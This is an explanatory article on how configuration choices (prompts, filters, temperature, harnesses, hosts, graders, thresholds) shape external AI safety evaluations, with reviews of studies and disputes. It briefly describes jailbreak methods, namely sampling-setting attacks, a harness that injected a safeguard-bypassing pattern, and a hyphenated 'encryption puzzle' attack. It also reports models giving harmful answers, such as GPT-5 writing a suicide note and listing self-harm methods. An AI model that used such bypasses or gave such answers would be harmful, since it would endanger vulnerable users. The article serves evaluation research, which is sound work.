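# Should external AI evaluations use the developer's recommended settings or the settings a misuser would choose?

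## What are the settings of an evaluation, and who chooses them?

An AI evaluation is a test in which someone gives an AI system an input and scores the output. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google evaluate their own models. External evaluators, which include government institutes, nonprofits, companies, campaign groups and academic teams, also evaluate these models. Governments, buyers and developers use the results to judge what a model can do and how safe it is to release.

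An evaluation score depends on both the model and the settings the tester chooses: the instructions the model receives, the tools it can use, the time and money it may spend, the filters around it and the rule for marking its answers. These settings are usually called the configuration, which OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defines as the exact system and test conditions beyond the model's name.

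Developers and external evaluators often disagree about which settings to use. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model helped with a cyberattack. The developer may object that the evaluator ignored the developer-recommended settings, meaning the configuration that the developer advises or ships. The evaluator may reply that attackers ignore them too, and that a safety test should use realistic misuse settings, meaning the configuration that a misuser of a stated type, skill, budget, time and access would plausibly use.

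Which settings an external evaluator can choose depends on its access to the model. Many academic teams and campaign groups work through the public app or the API (the interface through which other software sends requests to a model), so they can change only what a customer can change. A few evaluators get more access. OpenAI says that METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, have read the reasoning traces of its models since GPT-5. These traces record a model's intermediate reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, received a set of malicious cyber queries from OpenAI for its test of GPT-5.5. Some external work consists more of reviewing documents than of running models. For example, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and questioned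 whether the tests behind it were sensitive enough.

### One request, from the user to the score

A tester might name a piece of server software and ask a model to find a flaw in it and write code that exploits the flaw.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the request. The developer writes it in a consumer app, and whoever builds on the model writes it in the API. Anthropic publishes the system prompts it uses, so a tester can copy them. Developers also suggest prompts to their customers, and these do not always make a model more cautious. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* includes sample prompts meant to help the model finish work without stopping for needless approval, and one tells it to leave out unsolicited warnings, disclaimers and compliance checklists about hypothetical risks. An evaluator who used that prompt would be following the developer's advice,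 and would probably record fewer warnings than one who left the system prompt empty.

The next settings are the safeguards meant to stop harmful use: refusal training, filters, monitors and account bans. Refusal training is part of the model itself, while filters run outside it. Many filters are classifiers, separate AI systems that read the request or the answer and block what looks dangerous. An evaluator can easily confuse a classifier's block with the model's own refusal, because Anthropic's API returns the same stop code for both, and only a further field shows which classifier acted. The difference matters for misuse because someone who obtains a copy of the model gets its refusal training but not the classifiers.

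A block may also change which model answers. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes how a customer can have the API pass a blocked request to a different Claude model, which replies in the same response. Later turns of that conversation can go straight to the substitute for about an hour. The response names the model that produced it, but a tester who saves only the text could credit Claude Fable 5 with an answer from the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's own apps have a similar automatic switching setting, which determines whether a flagged message moves the conversation to another model or pauses it.

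If the request gets through, the model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each candidate token *i* it computes a score *z*, and the sampling parameters turn these scores into a random draw. The best-known parameter is the temperature, *T*:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here p_i is the probability of drawing token *i*, and the sum runs over all candidates. In a hypothetical example, only three tokens could open the reply to the exploit request: "Sorry" (score 2), "Here" (score 1) and "Sure" (score 0).

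| Temperature | "Sorry" | "Here" | "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

A lower temperature makes the sampler choose the most likely token more often, and a higher one spreads its choices more evenly. If the first word determined whether the model refused, ten independent tries would all end in refusal about 24% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, and less than 2% of the time at a temperature of 1. Another parameter, top-p, limits the sampler to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. With top-p at 0.9 and the temperature at 1, "Sorry" and "Here" together reach 91%, so "Sure" is excluded.

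Customers can no longer choose sampling settings such as temperature on some of the newest models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells them to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k because some values return an error. OpenAI tells customers to remove temperature and top-p whenever a GPT-6 model reasons before answering, which GPT-6 Astra always does. Arguments about temperature therefore concern older models and models people run on their own machines.

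Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model thinks before and during its answer, and its default differs between models from the same company. Claude Fable 5.2 defaults to high effort and Claude Opus 5.5 to medium. Anthropic warns that customers who switch between them without setting the level will see the change only in cost, speed and results. A tester who runs both models at their defaults therefore allows Fable 5.2 more thinking than Opus 5.5.

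Finding a flaw in server software takes many steps, so the tester will probably put the model in a harness, or scaffold, which is the software that supplies prompts, tools, memory and retries. Here the harness might offer a command line and a copy of the server, run the code the model writes, return the error messages and let it try again. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on its long cyber exercises when the harness used compaction, which preserves the relevant context as a session grows. "Harness" can also mean the infrastructure that runs the tasks, records them and adds up the grades. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this the evaluation harness, and calls the software around the model the agent harness.

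The budget limits the tokens, attempts, time and money the model may use. Extra attempts can raise or lower a score, depending on how the tester counts them. Anthropic describes two measures. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in *k* tries, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. A model that succeeds three times in four has a pass@3 of about 98% and a pass^3 of about 42%. An attacker who needs one working exploit cares about pass@k, while a company whose customers expect consistent service cares about pass^k.

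The grader comes last and turns the output into a score. It may be code that checks whether the exploit ran, another AI model applying a written rubric, or a human expert. Code costs little to run and is repeatable, but it can mark down a valid answer that the programmer did not foresee. For example, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better.

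Elicitation is the work of drawing out what a model can do, through prompting, tools, larger budgets or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's reported test score and the score it reaches under stronger elicitation.

### Three thresholds

People in these disputes use the word "threshold" for three cut-offs that have little to do with each other.

The company that hosts a model sets the level at which its filters block content, and customers can often change that level. According to Google's *Safety settings*, the adjustable filters in the Gemini API are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, although some protections, such as those for child safety, always stay on. A customer can choose to block content with a high, medium or even low probability of being unsafe. This probability is different from severity. Google's example is that "The robot punched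 me" may be more likely to count as unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", although the second describes something worse. On Google Cloud, the default method in Google's *Safety and content filters* uses both probability and severity, so the same Gemini model with the same named setting can block a text on one Google service and return it on the other.

Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, has a stricter default. According to its *Configure content filters*, the default blocks medium- and high-severity content, and customers need approval to turn the filters off. But the four main categories are violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and the exploit request fits none of them well. For cyber requests, Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5 a wider "safety margin" than earlier models, so the classifier blocks more harmless requests in order to miss fewer dangerous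 ones.

The evaluator chooses the grading threshold, which is the cut-off at which a response counts as harmful or a task as solved. Suppose a model returns code that crashes a server without taking control of it. A grader that counts any working attack code as harmful will record a safety failure, while one that requires full control of the machine will not. If a task has several graders, the evaluator also chooses whether to require all of them to agree or to add up their scores and set a pass mark.

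A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer promises stronger protections. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve companies' policies, most of which set such thresholds and compare them with test results. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also uses capability levels. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company will not deploy a model at the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced in September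 that GPT-6 Astra had become the company's first model at that level.

Confusing a model's safeguards with its capability produces arguments in which both sides are right. An evaluator who gets a harmful answer past a filter has shown that the filter can be bypassed, but this is very little evidence about whether the model is Critical. A developer who replies that the model falls below its capability threshold has not rebutted the finding about the filter. The capability threshold also depends on the test's settings, because OpenAI describes what Astra can do "with the right tools and access", so a test with poor tools could not show that a model falls short of it.

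### Neither option is a single configuration

"Developer-recommended" can mean at least four things: the API defaults, which for Gemini leave the adjustable filters off; the API with an advised system prompt and filters switched on; the consumer app, where the developer picks the system prompt and a flagged message may go to another model; or the developer's best harness. OpenAI, for example, advises evaluators on getting the most out of its models and asks those who test capability to run at least a baseline in Codex, its coding agent. That recommendation leads to a stronger test than many outsiders would run unprompted, so a developer's recommended settings don't always make its models look safer.

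Misuse settings vary even more. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the AAIMES Network, an international network of government bodies that work on AI testing, treats typical, sophisticated and malicious users as different contexts. It also distinguishes a single attempt from asking the same thing in hundreds of different ways. A novice with a chat app cannot change the system prompt and may give up after a few refusals. Someone with API access can write a system prompt, raise the effort setting and build a harness, but still faces the developer's classifiers. For example, OpenAI reports that UK AISI's testers used Codex to build a harness around GPT-5.5 that inserted a safeguard-bypassing pattern into the conversation and kept it there from turn to turn. An expert who holds the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, can set any temperature, run the model with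 no outside filter and train the refusals away, within the limits of the available hardware.

Misusers also vary in more than one kind of skill. In its draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards), Anthropic scores expertise in cyberattacks separately from expertise in handling language models. A good hacker may be bad at jailbreaking, and someone who can jailbreak a model may not know how to use the exploit it produces.

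Access can also depend on who the user is. Claude Mythos 5.2 has the same capabilities as Claude Fable 5.2, but Anthropic offers it only to organisations it has verified. Evaluators would need to examine the verification process to judge whether a misuser could plausibly get access, because running the model doesn't test that process.

### Four claims a test may support

The right settings depend on what the evaluator wants to show. OpenAI sorts evaluation claims into three groups and recommends that evaluators state which kind they are making.

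The first is about capability, namely that the model can find and exploit the flaw. To test this, the tester wants the strongest credible harness, tools and budget, and doesn't want the model to refuse, because a refusal hides the ability being tested.

To test a claim about safeguards, an evaluation has to measure refusals and blocks. The filters have to be on and configured as they are for real users, and the attack has to match a stated adversary. If a classifier blocks a request for exploit code every time, the tester learns how the classifier handles that attack but not whether the model could have written the code.

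An evaluation can support a claim that one model outperforms another only if it uses the same tasks, scoring and budget for both, and either one shared harness or a set of standard harnesses fixed in advance. Such a test can rank the models fairly but may still understate what each could do with tools made for it.

A footnote in OpenAI's playbook sets aside the question of how outsiders should test a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it can do. A fourth claim is about these tendencies in ordinary use, such as how often the product gives a worried user bad medical advice or volunteers something dangerous that nobody asked for. The case for testing the shipped configuration, with the developer's system prompt, filters and default effort, is strongest for this claim, because most people use the product under those conditions. A tester would learn little about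 ordinary behavior from the exploit request, since most users never send one.

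## How much do settings change the result?

To measure the effect of a setting, a researcher changes it while keeping the model and the questions the same. Gringras (2026) did this for harnesses in *Safety Under Scaffolding*. The experiment tested six models on four safety benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule), used each model in four ways, and scored 60,112 answers.

Gringras tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2, in the versions available in February 2026. Three of the four benchmarks were multiple-choice: BBQ, which measures social bias; TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions; and a set of opinion questions that measures sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The fourth combined XSTest and OR-Bench, which test whether a model refuses harmful requests but answers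 harmless ones that look harmful. Gringras set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it and registered the hypotheses before collecting data.

### Harness and question format

In the baseline condition, the model received each question in a single API call. The ReAct harness let it alternate between reasoning and using simple tools, such as a calculator, for up to five rounds. In the multi-agent harness, a second copy of the model criticised the first copy's answer, and the first copy could revise it once. In the map-reduce harness, the model split the question into sub-questions, answered each one separately, and combined the results.

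Averaged over all the benchmarks, 75.9% of answers were safe with direct calls, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. Gringras had decided beforehand to treat results within two percentage points of each other as equivalent, so only map-reduce had a meaningful average effect. It produced about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions than direct calls did.

Part of that loss probably comes from the test rather than a change in the models' safety. When map-reduce split a multiple-choice question, the calls that answered the sub-questions almost never received the answer options. Gringras reran 200 questions on five models with the options restored. Four models recovered 40% to 91% of what they had lost, and Llama 4 recovered nothing.

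This led Gringras to test question format separately, by giving five of the models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The questions included two sets that measure knowledge rather than safety.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (share of answers that resist it) | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
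| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

On the three safety benchmarks, switching between multiple-choice and open-ended questions changed the score by about 5 to 20 points, while two of the three harnesses changed it by less than one point. But code graded the multiple-choice answers by reading the chosen letter, and an AI judge scored the open-ended ones, so some of the gap between formats may come from the judge being too lenient or too strict.

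Models also changed rank. On the sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 did best in multiple-choice form, scoring 57.1% to Opus 4.6's 42.1%, but Opus led 75.0% to 60.0% in open-ended form. Changing the harness also changed the ranking. Llama 4 was the least safe of the five models with complete results when Gringras called them directly, but the second safest under map-reduce. Its score barely changed, from 67.0% to 67.9%, while the other models' scores fell.

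Changing the harness can move models' scores in opposite directions, which cancel out in the average. Under map-reduce, Opus resisted sycophancy 16.8 points less often and Llama 4 resisted it 18.8 points more often, so the average over models changed by only 0.4 points. The harness explained 0.5% of the variation in whether an answer was safe, compared with 15.1% for the benchmark, but DeepSeek's TruthfulQA score varied by 47.5 points across harnesses. Evaluators who want to know how a model behaves in a particular harness therefore have to test it in that harness.

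Gringras used Opus 4.6 to build most of the testing software, which could have favoured that model. Without Opus, the average map-reduce loss was still 5.6 points, down from 7.3. ReAct's tools were very basic, so its small effect is weak evidence about agents that can search the web or run code.

Harnesses seem to matter more when a task takes many steps. One example is SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software bugs. Epoch AI, which runs and collates benchmark results, reports that switching harness changes scores on this test by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model.

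### Wording of the instructions

A harness includes its own prompts, so its effect may come from the instructions in them. To check this, Gringras built three chains that each made the same four calls to the model and differed only in the strength of the instructions to look for bias or misconceptions.

The mildest wording changed BBQ accuracy by less than four points in every model. The strongest wording lowered it in all six models, by 2.3 points (Opus) to 22.0 points (Mistral Large 2). But on TruthfulQA, the strongest wording raised accuracy in all six, by 0.4 points (Opus) to 18.7 points (Llama 4).

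BBQ accuracy fell because the models became too cautious. Some BBQ questions cannot be answered from the accompanying passage, and the unbiased reply is that one cannot tell. With the strongest wording, the models also gave that reply to 31.6% of the answerable questions, up from 9.4%. The critic in the main experiment had a similar effect, raising accuracy from 96.8% to 98.6% on the unanswerable questions but lowering it from 84.9% to 67.9% on the answerable ones. A tester who used only the unanswerable questions would have concluded that the critic made the models less biased and missed the drop in accuracy on the answerable ones.

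A developer's suggested system prompt might have effects of this size too, but Gringras tested review steps inside a harness, not the prompts developers publish.

### Temperature and seed

Early evidence on sampling settings came from Huang and colleagues' *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023). They changed only how the model sampled its tokens and left the harmful requests as they were. For each request, they tried 49 combinations of sampling settings and drew eight answers from each, 392 in all. A scoring model picked the worst answer, and the attack counted as a success if a second model judged that answer harmful. On Llama 2 13B Chat, it succeeded for 89% of requests, compared with 31% for a well-known rival attack that adds computer-optimised text to the request.

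Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) object in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this comparison gave one method 392 chances per request and the other just one. They repeated the experiment on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. When they counted one answer per request, the success rate stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures. When they counted a request as a success if any of 49 answers was harmful, the rate rose with temperature.

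Temperature can matter much more in a test that allows many tries per request, as a persistent attacker would have, than in a test that allows one. Suppose that at a low temperature a model always complies with two harmful requests out of ten and always refuses the other eight, while at a high temperature it complies with each of the ten one time in five. With one try per request, the expected success rate is 20% at both temperatures. With 49 tries per request, it is still 20% at the low temperature but almost 100% at the high one.

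*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four models newer than Llama 2, each small enough to run on a single data-centre chip, with 876 harmful requests. Each model answered every request at four temperatures, with five random seeds per temperature. A seed is the number that starts the random draw, so a new seed can produce a different answer at the same temperature. An AI judge labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. The table gives the share of requests whose label changed when only the seed changed.

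| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

A higher temperature made individual answers less predictable, but it did not make the models comply more overall. Full compliance was lowest at a temperature of 1.0, at 3.0% of answers, perhaps because some of the output was too incoherent to count as help. The requests that got unstable answers were mostly borderline. In Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of requests for copyrighted text got unstable answers, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm did.

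In a common dispute, an evaluator publishes a harmful answer and the developer replies that it cannot reproduce it. Both may be reporting honestly, because answers to the same request can vary. For Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 1.0, a single answer matched the majority of five answers for only 90.3% of requests. One harmful transcript proves that the model can give such an answer, but is weak evidence of how often it does.

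Agents' results also vary from run to run. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to proposed US guidance on benchmarks, describes more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The same agent often got different results on the same task under identical conditions. Even when two agents have the same average score, one may fail on the same tasks every time, which an operator can plan around, while the other fails on different tasks in each run.

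### Why answers vary at temperature zero

The same prompt often produces different text even at a temperature of zero, where the sampler always takes the token with the highest score. In *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, Atıl, Aykent and colleagues (2025) ran five models through their APIs with settings that should have removed all randomness. Over ten runs of eight tasks, accuracy varied by up to 15%, and no model gave consistent answers on every task.

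The variation comes from rounding. A computer stores a limited number of digits for each value, so the order in which it adds values can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, each addition gives 1.004, which rounds to 1.00. If it adds the two small values first, it gets 0.008, and the total of 1.008 rounds to 1.01.

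A model's scores come from enormous numbers of such additions, and their order can depend on other customers' requests, because a server saves time by processing several requests together in a batch. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) reports an explanation from researchers at the company Thinking Machines Lab: the calculation may repeat exactly for batches of the same size, but the size changes with traffic, and the server may then add the numbers in a different order. The difference is usually too small to matter. But if "Sorry" and "Here" have almost the same score, it can change which word opens the reply, and the rest of the text follows from that word.

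In a small demonstration in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the open model Qwen3-8B answered one prompt at temperature zero, first alone and then in four different batches. The answer stayed the same in three of the batches, but in the other, which held eight identical prompts, it diverged at the 58th token. The hardware can matter too. Experiments in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) varied the type and number of chips along with the batch size. Accuracy changed noticeably when the model ran on 16-bit numbers, but the variation almost vanished with 32-bit numbers, which carry more digits.

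In Larsen's experiment at temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B produced identical text with all five seeds for 73.4% of requests, while Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. In at least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 cases, the label changed only because the AI judge labelled five identical answers differently. Evaluators therefore need repeated runs even at temperature zero.

### Benchmark libraries and hosting providers

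Two evaluators may unintentionally run the same benchmark differently. Epoch AI compared how four public software libraries run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Library | Default temperature | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | 0 | None |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | 0.5 | Depends on the model; none for reasoning models |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | 1.0 | None |
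| Groq's openbench | 0.5 | "You are a helpful assistant." |

The libraries also word the question differently, and only some tell the model to think step by step. These differences may not matter much here. Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, and got average scores between 74% and 80%. With only 198 questions, a score of 77% has a standard error of about three points, so chance could account for the spread. Epoch AI also found that developers' own GPQA-Diamond scores match independent runs.

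The company that hosts an open-weight model can make a much bigger difference. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) discusses a test in which the firm Artificial Analysis ran the larger gpt-oss model on a mathematics competition 32 times through each of several hosts, with reasoning effort set to high. Six hosts had a median score of 93.3%, while Amazon scored 83.3%, Microsoft's Azure 80.0% and CompactifAI 36.7%. CompactifAI sells compressed versions of open models, so it may have been serving something closer to a different model. Azure's outdated software ignored the effort setting and ran every request at medium effort. After Microsoft fixed this, Azure also scored 93.3%.

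Epoch AI tested hosts and found empty replies, replies cut off early, and length limits lower than advertised. Newer models were affected more, which is a problem for evaluators who want to test a model as soon as it comes out. The request format can also matter. The Chinese developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, between its own API format and the standard one that most hosts support.

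Faults like these lower a capability score, but they could raise a safety score. If a host cuts off an answer before the dangerous part, a grader may record the answer as harmless.

### Graders and cut-offs

The grader can change a result even when the model's answers stay the same. In a side test of commercial agent frameworks, Gringras found an error in the code that read multiple-choice answers. The code searched for a single capital letter, so when an answer began "I can determine that", it recorded "I" as the chosen option. One framework encouraged long answers and another one-letter answers, so the error produced a 48-point gap between them. Correcting it reduced the gap to 15 points. The statistical checks did not catch the mistake, and Gringras found it by reading the raw answers.

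Many safety tests check for stock refusal phrases such as "I can't help". This keyword matching can overstate or understate how often models give unsafe answers. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) found that one kind of attack on small open models succeeded 96.0% of the time according to keyword matching and 2.7% of the time according to an AI judge. Many of the answers counted as successes neither refused nor gave useful help. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a keyword detector labelled under 1% of answers from five models as unsafe and missed most of those that an AI judge labelled unsafe.

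AI judges agree with each other much better, though not perfectly. In Larsen's study two of them gave the same label to 89.1% of answers. But even a judge that is equally accurate for two models can make one look safer, as Chouldechova and colleagues show. Let *a* be the true share of harmful answers, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The expected score is then

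measured rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

In one example, two models both give harmful answers half the time, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of each model's answers. For the first model, the judge catches 76% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones, so the measured rate of harmful answers is 46%. For the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The second model looks more dangerous only because the judge makes different mistakes on its answers.

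Finally, the evaluator has to choose the grading threshold. Suppose a perfectly accurate grader scores ten answers from each of two models on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 10 (a complete and usable set of harmful instructions).

| | Scores of the ten answers | Harmful at 5 or above | Harmful at 8 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0, 1, 3, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8 | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Model B | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 8, 9, 10 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

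Model B looks safer with a cut-off of 5 and model A looks safer with a cut-off of 8, because model A often gives partial help, while model B usually refuses but gives nearly complete help when it doesn't. The higher cut-off is more informative if only complete instructions would help an attacker. The lower one is better if partial help is already dangerous or the product is meant for children. Readers can apply either cut-off if the evaluator publishes all twenty scores.

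The same choice arises in Larsen's data. Gemma 3 12B refused 78.5% of harmful requests and partly answered 14.4%. About 7% of its answers were unsafe if partial answers count as safe, and about 21% if they don't.

### Which settings matter most

The table ranks the settings by the largest effect each had in these experiments. The ranking is rough because the studies used different models and tests, and because the largest figure in a study is often an unusual case.

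| Setting | Largest effect | More typical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Grader | 93 points, keywords against an AI judge | Two AI judges disagree on about one answer in ten |
| Hosting provider | 57 points, including a host of compressed models | 0 to 13 points among the other hosts |
| Harness | 47.5 points, DeepSeek on TruthfulQA | Under 1 point for two harnesses and 7 for a third |
| Question format | 33 points, Opus 4.6 on sycophancy | 5 to 20 points on safety questions |
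| Wording of review instructions | 22 points, Mistral Large 2 on BBQ | Under 4 points on BBQ with mild wording |
| Chance variation at temperature zero | 15% in accuracy between runs | Labels change for 5% to 12% of harmful requests |
| A library's default prompt and temperature | 6 points, possibly due to chance | Small for reasoning models on simple tests |

The grading threshold and temperature are missing because their effects depend too much on the rest of the test. The threshold matters if many answers score near it, and temperature matters if the tester counts the worst of many answers.

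The evidence is thinnest for the models and risks that cause the most serious disputes. The studies of temperature and refusals used models with at most 13 billion parameters, and outsiders cannot repeat them on commercial models that no longer accept a temperature setting. The 93-point grader effect comes from three small models and 50 requests. The harness and format results come mainly from one researcher and from models that have since been replaced. Gringras left out dangerous capabilities such as hacking or help with biological weapons, partly because publishing such tests could reveal new methods of attack. The format effect went in opposite directions on safety and knowledge questions, so nobody can safely assume its size or even its direction for a test of dangerous knowledge.

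## Should a safety test run on the bare model or on the product people use?

Most people use AI models through an app, but outside evaluators usually test them through the API, which lets software send thousands of requests. A developer that dislikes a result can object that the evaluator tested the wrong system. Meta and OpenAI have both done so, and the objection is partly right.

"Bare model" usually means the API with no system prompt added. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, point out that even this is a product of sorts, because the developer decides which protections to leave on. For instance, Google's Gemini API still runs a child-safety classifier, while OpenAI offers moderation as a separate service that customers must call themselves. An app can add a hidden system prompt, more filters, age checks and crisis-line messages, and can select which model answers.

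### Election questions in 2024

In January 2024 the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news outlet Proof News and a lab at the Institute for Advanced Study, tested how well GPT-4, Gemini, Claude, Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral answered voters' questions. The organisers described the test in *AI doesn’t have all the answers* (2024), a Los Angeles Times opinion piece that the Las Vegas Sun reprinted. About 50 election officials, researchers, journalists and others took part, and the experts rated half of the answers inaccurate. Llama 2's answers included the false claim that Californians could vote by text message and a made-up service called "Vote by Text".

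The test used the interfaces that developers build on. Fortune (2024) reported that Meta's spokesman called the findings "meaningless" because they did not exactly mirror what a person typically experiences with a chatbot. He said developers should read Meta's guide to responsible use, but he wasn't sure whether the guide mentioned elections. Anthropic did not dispute the method. It said its model was not trained often enough to give real-time information about particular elections, and it would soon add a feature to give voters accurate information.

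The organisers had already conceded in their opinion piece that the developer interfaces don't always give the same answers as the web chatbots, but argued that chatbots and other AI services rely on these interfaces.

Meta was right that the test could not show how often a voter using a chatbot app would get a wrong answer. This matters because Angwin, Nelson and Palta (2024), in *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, concluded that AI models needed more guardrails before they were safe for voters to use. Some press coverage went further, such as the Washington Examiner's *Popular chatbots generating false election information could mislead voters* (2024), whose headline presented a test of developer interfaces as a finding about chatbots.

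But calling the test "meaningless" was too strong. A company that built a voter helpline on Llama 2 would have started from the model the experts tested, and a Meta spokesman could not say that Meta's guide would have warned the company about elections. Later that year, when the same group tested answers in Spanish, another Meta spokesman told Fortune that Llama 3 was meant for developers to build other products with. If so, the developer interface was a sensible place to test it, which weakens Meta's earlier objection.

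Some election researchers now test consumer products. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested the default consumer models of six developers and asked each one 15 ordinary questions and five adversarial ones per state.

### GPT-5 with and without a system prompt

SPLX, a company that sells attack simulations and protection for AI systems, tested GPT-5 within a day of its release in August 2025. For *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025), SPLX ran more than 1,000 attacks in each of three configurations: with no system prompt, with a basic safety prompt, and with a "hardened" prompt written by SPLX's product. It ran the same tests on GPT-4o. Higher scores are better.

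| | GPT-5, no prompt | GPT-5, basic | GPT-5, hardened | GPT-4o, no prompt | GPT-4o, basic | GPT-4o, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 11 | 57 | 55 | 29 | 81 | 97 |
| Security | 2.3 | 43.3 | 55.4 | 82.0 | 52.4 | 94.4 |
| Safety | 13.6 | 57.2 | 51.6 | 20.1 | 94.5 | 97.6 |
| Business alignment | 1.7 | 43.1 | 67.3 | 0.0 | 72.0 | 98.8 |

SPLX called GPT-5 without a system prompt "nearly unusable" for companies. It has a commercial interest in that verdict because it sells the remedy, but some of its own figures reflect poorly on that remedy. The hardened prompt lowered GPT-5's safety score by almost six points compared with the basic prompt, and lowered the overall score too. The overall score is hard to interpret because SPLX's post does not give the category weights. They must be unequal, since a plain average of GPT-5's category scores, including a perfect score for trustworthiness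 with either prompt, would have risen by about eight points.

The business alignment score shows a limit of testing a bare model. SPLX used it to measure whether a model refuses tasks outside its domain and avoids promoting competitors, but a model with no system prompt hasn't been told which business it works for. One would expect the scores of 1.7 and 0.0 from almost any model tested this way, so they are weak evidence of whether a company could use GPT-5 after telling it its job.

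According to CyberScoop's *Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?* (2025), an OpenAI spokesperson responded to SPLX's findings by saying that GPT-5 had been through StrongReject, an academic test of jailbreak resistance, and that the company was continually improving its safeguards. OpenAI did not say that SPLX had tested the wrong system. Microsoft had said its own testers found GPT-5 to have one of the strongest safety profiles of any OpenAI model. SPLX's chief technology officer answered that the two companies had probably run very specific tests with little relevance to industry.

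These results can all be true. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results on StrongReject, a test that inserts known jailbreaks into harmful requests. The version of GPT-5 that ChatGPT used by default in mid-August avoided unsafe answers 92.6% to 96.7% of the time, depending on the topic. One of SPLX's most effective attacks put hyphens between the characters of a request and presented it as an encryption puzzle. The two tests used different attacks and graders, and perhaps different versions of the model.

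SPLX's results support the modest claim that a business should not put GPT-5 in front of customers without instructions and further protection. They also support ranking GPT-4o above GPT-5, because GPT-4o had the higher overall score in all three configurations. They are not direct evidence about ChatGPT, because SPLX did not test the app.

### GPT-5 and questions about self-harm

The fullest dispute is over *The Illusion of AI Safety*, a report published in October 2025 by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. CCDH sent GPT-5 and GPT-4o 120 prompts each about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse. It judged 63 of GPT-5's answers harmful (53%), against 52 of GPT-4o's (43%). For example, Landymore reports in *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds* that GPT-5 wrote a fictional suicide note and listed methods of self-harm,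 while GPT-4o refused to write the note and answered the request for methods by telling the user to get help.

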